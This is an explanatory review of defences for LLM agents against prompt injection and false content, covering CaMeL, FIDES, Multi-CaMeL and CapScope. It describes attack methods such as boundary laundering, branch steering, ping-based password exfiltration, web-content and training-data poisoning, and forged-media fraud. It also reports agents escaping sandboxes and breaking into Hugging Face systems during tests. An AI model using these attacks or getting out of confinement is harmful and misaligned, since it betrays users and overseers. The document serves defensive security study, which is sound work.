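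They begin with the problem of telling where a piece of text came from. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that an ideal judge sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text. The judge's error rate is then

(1 − TV) / 2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and of untrusted text. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. If they are identical, TV is 0 and the judge can only toss a coin. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and the judge makes no mistakes. With a TV of 0.9, the judge is wrong 5% of the time. The same word has the same vector whoever wrote it, so there is some overlap, and the error cannot be zero.

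Second, the model combines information from all parts of its context to compute an answer, so untrusted text affects the calculations behind its decisions. Third, people can write the same content in endless ways, through paraphrase, translation, odd characters or meaningless additions. Training covers a finite number of these variations, and good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

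The formula is standard statistics, but its premise of overlap is only partly supported. Single words certainly overlap. Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occur in users' messages. But a model classifies a passage after many layers of processing that take account of its position and the markers around it. The researchers assume, but do not prove, that these later representations overlap too.

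The researchers support the assumption by measuring maximum mean discrepancy in Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, and they interpret this as a partial separation that fades. But the statistic does not measure overlap, because two clouds of points that lie close together without touching can have a small discrepancy and a TV of 1. The researchers also compared system prompts with chat messages, which differ in subject and style as well as in source. They are right that an outsider can forge many markers, but software like StruQ's can delete the forgeries before the model reads the text.

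The third step proves less than the theorem needs. Testing a finite number of wordings does not establish how a model treats the others, but the proof concludes that the model must fail on one of them. The image classifiers with limited sensitivity, discussed earlier, learn from a finite set of pictures, yet they have a proof that covers infinitely many altered ones. Nobody has a comparable proof for an agent's decisions about tools, but finite training alone doesn't rule one out. The theorem must also require the model to be useful, because a model that refuses everything and never uses a tool or writes to memory would trivially satisfy the property.

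The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would treat equivalent texts alike and so satisfy the property. In the researchers' experiment, five known attacks on two small models changed the length and tone of the answers, but both models refused every harmful request, so neither violated the property under its strict definition.

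Even if every premise holds, the theorem rules out only an error rate of zero. An error rate of one in a million requires a TV of 0.999998, which is consistent with the argument. Pant and colleagues accept this and recommend several imperfect layers of defence. A low average error rate would not make a model secure, because an attacker searches for the texts on which the model errs. Nasr's results are better evidence than the theorem that such texts exist and that people can find them for the defences available so far.

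The theorem also doesn't apply to models that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction, for example with separate encoders or a permanent source tag that outside text cannot alter. ASIDE, which the researchers cite as an early step in this direction, gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer on. The model would then have a reliable signal of where each word came from, but it would still have to learn to act on it. A developer can also have ordinary software, rather than the model, control which tool calls go ahead, as in CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025.

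## System designs that limit what untrusted input can do

Training and filtering are meant to stop a model from obeying planted text. Other designs use ordinary software to limit what an attacker gains when the model is fooled, as it sometimes will be. Web browsers similarly run strangers' scripts but don't let them read the user's files.

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue for taking the decision away from the model. Suppose a colleague who is authorised to approve payments writes a note asking for one, and an attacker writes a note with the same words. A defence that checks only the text must treat them alike, so it either pays the attacker or refuses the colleague. The software that fetched the notes can tell them apart if it recorded who wrote each.

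### Two models with different powers

In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Suppose a user wants some meeting notes summarized and the summary sent to an employee. The privileged model directs software to fetch the notes, pass them to the quarantined model and send the summary. It refers to the notes only by a variable name. If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

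The split protects the agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) but not the data in those actions, because a hijacked quarantined model can still return a false summary.

### One task through CaMeL

CaMeL, the 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds a program and a record of where each value came from. Suppose the user writes, "Send the sales report to the address in Bob's latest email." The privileged model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, much like this one, which is adapted from an example in *CaMeLoT* by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026):

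```
message = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report",
                                message, EmailAddress)
report = get_file("sales_report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches Bob's email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model does not see the contents.
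2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address and nothing else.
3. It attaches a record to every value, listing the value's sources and who may read it. The address inherits the record of the email it came from.
4. It fetches the report, whose record might list the sales team as its permitted readers.
5. Before it sends anything, it runs a policy, a small function that examines the action, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the action.

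Suppose Bob's email contains a planted instruction to forward all the user's files to a stranger. An ordinary agent might obey it. In this design, the program has no line that forwards files, and text that arrives after planning cannot add one.

The attacker can still change the address. The email might say that Bob has moved to a new account and give the attacker's address, which the quarantined model would return after a reasonable reading of the message. The interpreter then blocks the outgoing email if the policy requires recipients to be on the report's list of readers, but the attacker gets the report if the policy lets the user's files go to any address.

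A stricter policy, like the rule Nikolaou and colleagues give for direct messages, could refuse every recipient that comes from untrusted text. This would stop the attack but also block the user's genuine request, since the address has to come from the email. The system could ask the user to confirm the address, but this only helps a user who knows Bob's real one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues also warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that people who see many such prompts tire of them and may approve without checking.

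CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a long task may fail near its end. CaMeLoT, an extension, also checks the program before it runs. It maps all the paths the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, the privileged model receives that path and can write a better plan. The check treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

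### Labels and noninterference

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which is decades older than language models. Every value has a label, and an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to", states where values with that label may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the two most common sets of labels:

- **Integrity.** The labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, but not the other way round.
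- **Confidentiality.** The labels are L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊑ H. Public data may go where secrets are allowed, but secrets may not go where only public data is.

*SPA* (2026) traces the integrity rule to Biba and the confidentiality rule to Bell and LaPadula, whose work predates AI agents.

When a program combines two values, the result gets the lowest label that both may flow to. The symbol for this operation is ⊔. For example, T ⊔ U = U, because text that comes partly from an untrusted source is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

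FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies these labels to a planner that chooses one action at a time. The planner's context has a label that combines the labels of everything it has read. If a tool's policy requires a trusted context, FIDES blocks that tool once the planner has read a stranger's email. FIDES therefore puts a tool's result in a hidden variable whenever reading it would change the context's label. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract an answer from it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a looser design in which the model that reads untrusted text may also call tools if the labels permit each call.

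The property that researchers would like to prove about such systems is noninterference. For integrity, it means that changing the untrusted input cannot change anything with a trusted label. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the definition compares probabilities:

P(*o* | *t*, *u*) = P(*o* | *t*, *u*′)

for every trusted input *t*, every pair of untrusted inputs *u* and *u*′, and every trusted outcome *o*. In the example with Bob, the decision to send one email is the same whatever Bob's message contains, so it can have a trusted label. The recipient changes with the message and must have an untrusted one. For confidentiality, the definition is the same with "secret" in place of "untrusted" and "public" in place of "trusted".

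In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. They prove a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result, and the interpreter that runs the agents is part of the same verified code.

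Their version of the property is termination-insensitive, so it ignores differences that arise only because one run stops early or never finishes. Someone who sees that a policy blocked a run may therefore learn, for example, whether a secret number was above a limit. The language also has an *endorse* command that marks an untrusted value as trusted, for instance after the user has confirmed Bob's address. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee.

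According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one agent loop, but by design it doesn't track secrets that influence which action comes next. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and they found two ways for secrets to escape its tracking.

The first leak can occur when a program skips a line of code. Suppose a program sets a variable *rich* to true and then, by way of a second variable, sets it to false if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes *rich*, so CaMeL never marks *rich* as secret. A later line can then send an email whenever *rich* is true, which reveals the high balance. The second leak occurs because the software around the interpreter runs the program again after a failure. Each blocked attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

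The first leak would be hard for an attacker to exploit, because the planner writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. But the planner might write code with this leak by accident, and a proof would cover that case too.

All these guarantees depend on correct labels for incoming data and on software that checks every action. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES does not protect against an attacker who can write a tool's description. Noninterference also allows anything the policy permits, so verifying a system does not fix a poor policy.

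### Results and lost tasks

AgentDojo, the test environment from the previous section, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals across office work, Slack, banking and travel. FIDES stopped every attack in it when given suitable policies, but every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through when there were no policy checks.

With the policies applied to both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The basic planner reads everything directly, so its context soon becomes untrusted and the policies block many of its later actions. With the policies off, the extra machinery in FIDES lowered the completion rate by 6.3% relative to the basic planner.

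Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, or about 0.15%. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. Switching them on halved CaMeL's completion rate. A likely reason is that when a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number has to come from the bill, so a rule against untrusted recipients also blocks the payment the user wants.

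Costa and colleagues classify tasks by how much the planner needs to know about the data. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Sending a report to the address in Bob's email is data-independent, because the planner can keep the address in a variable without reading it. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the planner must read the list before it can choose the actions. Anyone who can write to the list can therefore influence what the agent does. Hiding the list from the planner prevents this, but then the agent can't complete the task.

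### Instructions that cross from one agent to another

Developers increasingly divide work among several agents, with an orchestrator that delegates to specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail in such a system even if every agent runs CaMeL.

Researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked a group of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising all the applicants. The database agent fetched the records, and the orchestrator had them summarised. Neither agent's planner received the planted text, so neither agent changed its program. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its request to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole request as trusted input from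 its user, so its planner followed the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that almost any hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data and agents can put a tool's result into a later request.

Multi-CaMeL splits each call between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which stays in variables the planner cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Each call also includes the records of the data's sources and readers.

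They compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. Each figure is the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
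| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided, though attacks in other tests have succeeded against every leading model. The researchers also set no policies, so the table shows only how well control flow was protected. An attack that only changes an address inside a planned email would not violate that protection.

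On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a specialist returned readings for nearby dates because it could not find any for the requested dates, the orchestrator's program sometimes used them without detecting the mismatch.

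Multi-CaMeL inherits the first of the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL. Its security proof covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes orders from one other agent. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need a different protocol.

### Choosing the next step from a screenshot

An agent that operates a computer by screenshot uses actions like "click at this point" rather than "send this email to this address". A planner without access to the screen can't determine where the buttons are or whether a cookie banner covers them. Policies are also hard to write, because the same click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer.

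In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write one long program in advance, with branches for the situations it can foresee. At each branch, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen. A second call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and answers yes or no. The interpreter follows the matching branch. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the steps in the longer programs were fallbacks that never ran.

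The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They measured this on 109 tasks, apparently those that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The protected agent solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. In real use, retrying may not help if the first attempt has already sent an email or deleted a file.

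They also report an improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 24.4% to 29.0%. The 29.0% figure allows three attempts and counts 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as solved by default. On first attempts, the protected agent solved 51 of the other 339 tasks, or 15.0%. The unprotected agent's 24.4% seems to correspond to 60 of the same 339, or 17.7%, so protection probably reduced this model's accuracy slightly.

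The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker cannot add a branch to the planner's program but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, they drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a routine step to find and close cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website.

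Comparing the vision model's answer with the page's code exposed the fake in simple banner advertisements, where the code identifies the frame as an advertisement. The comparison failed for more flexible banners that let the attacker rewrite that part of the code. In another test, the researchers altered an advertisement's pixels using the gradient. The vision model then returned plausible coordinates for the target element, and the attack passed even a check by a second model. This design rules out commands from strangers, but it still depends on a model that can resist altered images.

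Foerster and colleagues used no policies in these tests, so their results are a worst case. For browsers, it may be better to apply policies to the web requests that clicks produce, because a request to post a comment, for example, has a clear meaning whichever button the agent clicked. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes ceLLMate, which works this way. Most desktop programs have no comparable layer where actions can be checked.

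### Simpler limits on what an agent may do

A developer can get some of this protection without tracking values, for example by never giving the same agent all three of untrusted input, private data, and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three to steal any data: the outsider's email, Copilot's access to internal documents, and the image request that carried the data out.

The rule excludes useful products such as an email assistant, which reads strangers' messages, holds private ones and sends replies. Dividing the work among several agents helps only if the agent that reads the messages cannot pass planted text to the others as an instruction. The rule protects only secrets, so it would not stop planted text from making a shopping agent buy the wrong watch.

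Designers can also easily overlook ways for an agent to send information out. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running most commands that could contact unknown servers, but it ran *ping*, which checks whether a server responds, without asking. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a planted instruction could make the agent put passwords into the server name that *ping* looks up, so that the lookup sent them to the attacker.

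Another simple approach is to fix an agent's permissions before it reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that does this for programming agents. A model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Software turns the prediction into a list of permissions, called capabilities, and stores the list where the agent cannot change it. When the agent delegates a job to another agent, it can pass on only permissions from that list.

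In one example, a test program's output includes a forged notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace the old one. The agent that runs the tests reads the notice and may believe it, but it has no permission to edit source files. A separate agent edits those files and does not read the test output.

Bouras and colleagues ran five repair tasks with instructions planted in five kinds of places, such as documentation and test output. The attacker's action occurred in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 in three other configurations. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72.

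CapScope's overhead is low because its guarantees are weaker than CaMeL's. An attacker who deceives the agent can still misuse any permission the agent holds, and can leak secrets through a permitted read followed by a permitted write. A permitted command may also run untrusted code from the project, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose that, in organisations that already control who may do what, an action should go ahead only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben, both need permission to update that record. They prove that no action can then exceed the permissions of anyone recorded as having influenced it. This guarantee covers everyone who actually influenced the action only if the system records the author of every input that affects the model.

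They do not say how many useful tasks the rule would allow, and on the open web it would probably allow few. Applied strictly, it would stop a shopping agent from buying anything after reading product reviews, because the reviewers have no authority to spend the user's money.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security organisations. They argue that developers should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, and enforce security rules outside the model. A person can read such a rule and check it against a specification. If a developer tightens a rule and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, everything the rule prohibited before stays prohibited, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

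The paper examines eleven attacks on real products, including the *ping* attack, and finds that in every case the system failed to control where information could flow. The researchers made this diagnosis after the fact and did not test whether the missing controls would have stopped the attacks without also blocking ordinary work.

They also consider the objection that capable agents will find a way around any confinement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so during internal tests with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. A shared service that supplied software packages let the agents exchange messages between separate sandboxes and reach the internet, and they broke into systems at Hugging Face. The researchers reply that the confinement was incomplete, because the service made unauthorised outside requests on the agents' behalf. This explanation is fair, but it means that security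 depends on finding every indirect route, which the researchers admit is difficult in large systems.

Tracking information has two further problems. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so the answer has to take the combined label of everything in the context. In a long task, nearly every value may end up labeled both secret and untrusted, and the labels then no longer distinguish one value from another.

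The other problem is that somebody has to write a policy suited to each task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a project tracker. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while a stranger's text is already in the context. Developers could have a model write the policy, but security would then depend again on a model's judgement. CapScope reduces this risk by showing the model only the request and the file names, so an attacker who controls only file contents cannot influence the policy, although the model may still write a wrong one.

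The paper also concedes that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would probably not be enough. An agent that ignores every planted command must still take some values from untrusted text, and an attacker who supplies those values can misdirect an action the user requested.

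## False content that contains no instructions

Any assistant that looks things up depends on what other people have written. A user who asks which watch to buy wants the assistant to use what it reads, so an assistant that repeats a lie from a product page is doing what the user asked, but with false information.

An instruction looks out of place in a product review, so a filter can search for text addressed to AI systems or for requests for action. But a false review has the same form as a true one. "The battery lasts two days" is true of some watches and false of others, and a filter can't tell which from the sentence alone. The commercial filter that Zendel and colleagues tested stopped most planted instructions but let most fake reviews through. To do much better, it would have to determine whether the reviews were true, which is roughly what the user asked the assistant to do.

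### A wristband and a hot-dog contest

In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed that false web content can lead AI models to recommend a product that does not exist, in this case a smart wristband called the Apollo-9. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider invented the wristband for CCTV's reporters and gave it "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". He published more than a dozen promotional articles about it using a tool for generative engine optimisation, which means writing web content so that AI systems will cite it. Two AI models then recommended the wristband, within hours according to China Daily and within days according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). Although real wristbands had plenty of coverage, no page contradicted the claims about this one.

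The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that most chatbots soon corrected their answers, but some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast. It also describes a boiler manufacturer that bought a six-month optimisation package and appeared at the top of several assistants' recommendations during that time. One market research firm put the revenue of China's optimisation industry at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025. Much of the industry's work may be honest, since companies can also use these methods to make accurate information easier to find.

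In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain describes how he got AI systems to repeat a false claim by publishing a single page. On a personal website that few people visit, he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking. A Business Insider reporter then published a rival page naming herself the champion, but the AI tool she was trying to fool still named Germain. He suspects this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

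Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog contests between journalists, so the test does not show how easily one page could change an answer on a well-covered subject. The Star quotes Qing Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that niche topics are the easiest to manipulate because the AI has little else to draw on.

### From a planted page to a finished report

A deep-research agent splits a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report. A false claim has to get through four stages, and somebody could catch it at each:

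1. The search engine ranks the pages. It can leave out a site that appeared last week or that shares its text with fifty others.
2. The agent chooses which results to read. It can check who runs a site and what they sell.
3. The agent condenses what it has read into notes. "The seller claims two weeks of battery life" easily becomes "battery life: two weeks", and after that no later step can tell who made the claim. The agent can avoid this by keeping the source attached to each note.
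4. The agent writes the answer. A separate check can compare each statement with sources that the agent did not use.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI research agents accept false claims from documents they retrieve. The researchers took 100 research tasks from an existing benchmark and had a language model invent a false conclusion for each. The model then wrote supporting documents in the style of scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social-media posts, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers added these to the material that two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, rather than publishing them on the web. Each agent ran on three language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its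 own.

The table shows the average failure rate across the six combinations of agent and model. Except where noted, the agents received three documents written in the style of papers from prestigious institutions.

| What the researchers varied | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Number of planted documents | None 0%, one 54.7%, two 59.5%, three 61.0%, four 60.3%, five 58.3% |
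| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |
| When the documents arrived | Before the research 40.5%, during it 44.2%, just before the final writing 85.5% |
| Standing of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news 44.0%, post 37.5% |

Moving a false page from the top of the search results to the bottom made almost no difference, so a search engine has to leave such a page out altogether. Timing mattered much more. If a false document arrived early, the agent might find something better during the rest of its research, but one that arrived just before the final writing usually went straight into the report. The agents were also more likely to accept documents that looked like papers or came from impressive institutions, and an attacker can imitate both for free.

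The three language models that ran the agents were among five that had checked the documents beforehand, investigating each one separately with the help of a search engine. All five models classified every one of the 5,933 documents as misleading. So the three models could detect these falsehoods when that was their whole task, but often did not while writing a report.

The test may understate the risk, because the researchers rewrote or dropped any document that even one of the five models accepted as real, which excluded subtler lies that might have worked better. It may also overstate the risk, because they put the documents directly within the agents' reach, whereas a real attacker first has to get a page ranked. They could not alter the search in Google's Gemini Deep Research, so they supplied the documents as local files. One document misled it in 27% of reports, and three documents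 misled it in 54%. An agent may reasonably trust files from its own user more than search results.

### What five matching pages are worth

How far should several pages that agree raise a reader's confidence? Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 999, a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that a page making the claim is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the odds by ten for each independent page. Five such pages give

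1 × 10⁵ to 999 = 100,000 to 999,

which is a probability of about 99%.

If four of the pages copied the fifth, they add no evidence, so the reader may multiply the odds by ten only once. That gives odds of 10 to 999, or about 1%. If the author would have published the claim whether or not it was true, as a seller might, the page is equally likely in both cases. The factor is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.1% however many pages the author puts up.

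A reader seldom knows which of these cases applies, and even a slight suspicion changes the result sharply. Suppose each of five independent authors has a 50% chance of publishing the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false, which is the same tenfold ratio. The probability that all five pages appear is then about 3.1% if the claim is true and 0.00003% if it is false. If there is also a 1% chance that a seller is running a campaign that would produce all five pages regardless, these probabilities become about 4.1% and 1.0%. The pages now favour the claim by a factor of about 4 instead of 100,000, and its probability is about 0.4%. For the claim to reach 50%, the reader would have to put the chance of a campaign below about 1 in 32,000.

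So the reader has to estimate how far the sources depend on one another and what their authors stand to gain. Neither can be judged from the number of pages, which a campaign can increase at will. By this standard, the agents in the deep-research study were right to give little weight to the second and third documents, but they gave too much to the first.

Some of the copies may come from other AI systems. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, groups of agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web. A few agents had instructions to promote one of 540 invented claims. When another agent accepted the claim, it published a supporting article that the rest could find. In the most susceptible setting, 96.0% of the other agents accepted the claims, and acceptance barely fell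 after the promoters stopped. Acceptance also stayed high when only the promoters published articles, so it did not depend on the extra copies, though these would still mislead anyone who counted each article as separate evidence.

### True statements arranged to mislead

Checking every sentence is not enough either, because an account can mislead without containing a false sentence. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours that circulated on Twitter during six news events. For each rumour, GPT-4.1-mini selected true fragments from reports of the event, arranged them into a series of posts that suggested the rumour, and checked the posts against the reports. The model was not allowed to present the rumour as fact.

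One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. Neither fact shows that he died first, but the model given the posts inferred that he did.

Fourteen models read such posts, and twelve accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded in 77.0% of cases, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt produced the posts. Hu and colleagues then had five separate runs of a model vote on each rumour, and the majority vote still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of them, depending on the group of models. Another model, which reviewed the posts and all five reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

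Some of these rumours would probably have persuaded a careful person too. In one example, the posts reported that an aircraft's radar signal was lost and that a timestamp showed 9:39, and the rumour was that the aircraft vanished from radar at 9:39. The set also includes rumours that were unverified rather than known to be false. The acceptance rates therefore overstate how often the models reasoned badly, but they show that an attacker can often lead a model to the desired conclusion without writing a false sentence.

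### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

A false belief does most harm when an agent acts on it, and Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found that agents often act on information they doubt. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, of which 79 asked for passwords or payments and 117 concerned practical matters such as a changed schedule or location. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for actions such as sending payments and messages.

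| Model | Acted on false notices, no rating requested | Acted on false notices after rating them | Acted on those rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Asking for a rating made most of the models more careful. Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average without that question, so a test that begins by asking for a rating will make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

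Much of the gap between rating and action arises because the models obey the user. They acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when the user asked for the action directly, but on 27% when the user forwarded the notice and asked them to deal with it appropriately. Making the notices look more like scams lowered the average credibility rating by almost a full point but reduced the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

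Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of the five, rejected every request for a password or payment but acted on 48% of the false practical notices. Such notices are hard to judge, because a model cannot check whether a fictional organisation has moved its meeting, and a person would often act on them too. The other four models are small and fairly old, so their rates may be poor evidence about current commercial agents.

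### Forged documents and accomplices

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fraudster could persuade agents built on newer models to give up their users' money or private data. It based 152 scenarios on real frauds, in Chinese and English settings, and included four versions of each, for a total of 608 tasks. Another language model played the fraudster. It could hold a long conversation, change tactics after a refusal, and support its story with forged photographs, documents, websites, apps and videos. The agent had 50 simulated apps in which it could check the story or make a payment. An attack counted as successful only if the records showed that the agent had lost money or leaked sensitive information.

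Success rates ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran 86 scenarios on all seven models with and without the forged media, which raised the average success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%. The agents also checked 65.1% of the points they could have verified when they received the media, up from 54.7% without it.

More checking did not help because the agents often checked one forgery against another. In one case, the fraudster posed as the user's spouse and proposed a family trip. GPT-5.6 Sol compared a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, all made by the fraudster, found that the details matched, and paid. The agent reads such images correctly, but their contents are false, so they do not have to deceive a vision encoder as the altered watch photos did.

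The hardest version of each scenario also included accomplices, who confirmed the story when the agent asked them. Across all 152 scenarios, the average success rate was 27.4% with accomplices and 19.9% in the next-hardest version. (The 19.9% matches the figure for the 86 scenarios only by coincidence.) The versions also differed in other ways, such as the fraudster's script, so the accomplices may not account for the whole increase.

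### False content in the training data

False content can also enter a model's weights if developers collect it from the web and train on it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The phrase only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that so few documents could teach a model a false belief. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied false beliefs directly in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts asserted arson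 arrests in 15 of 36 answers to general questions about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than a few planted pages would make up in a commercial model's training data.

### What checking can achieve

The simplest remedy is to compare a claim with a reference that the attacker cannot edit, such as an official register or the user's own bank records. For example, a register of approved medical devices could have cast doubt on the claim that the Apollo-9 measures blood sugar. But registers don't cover which watch is most comfortable or which plumber is polite, and an assistant that trusted only established references would never recommend a good new product. The remedy therefore works best for claims that some institution has a duty to record.

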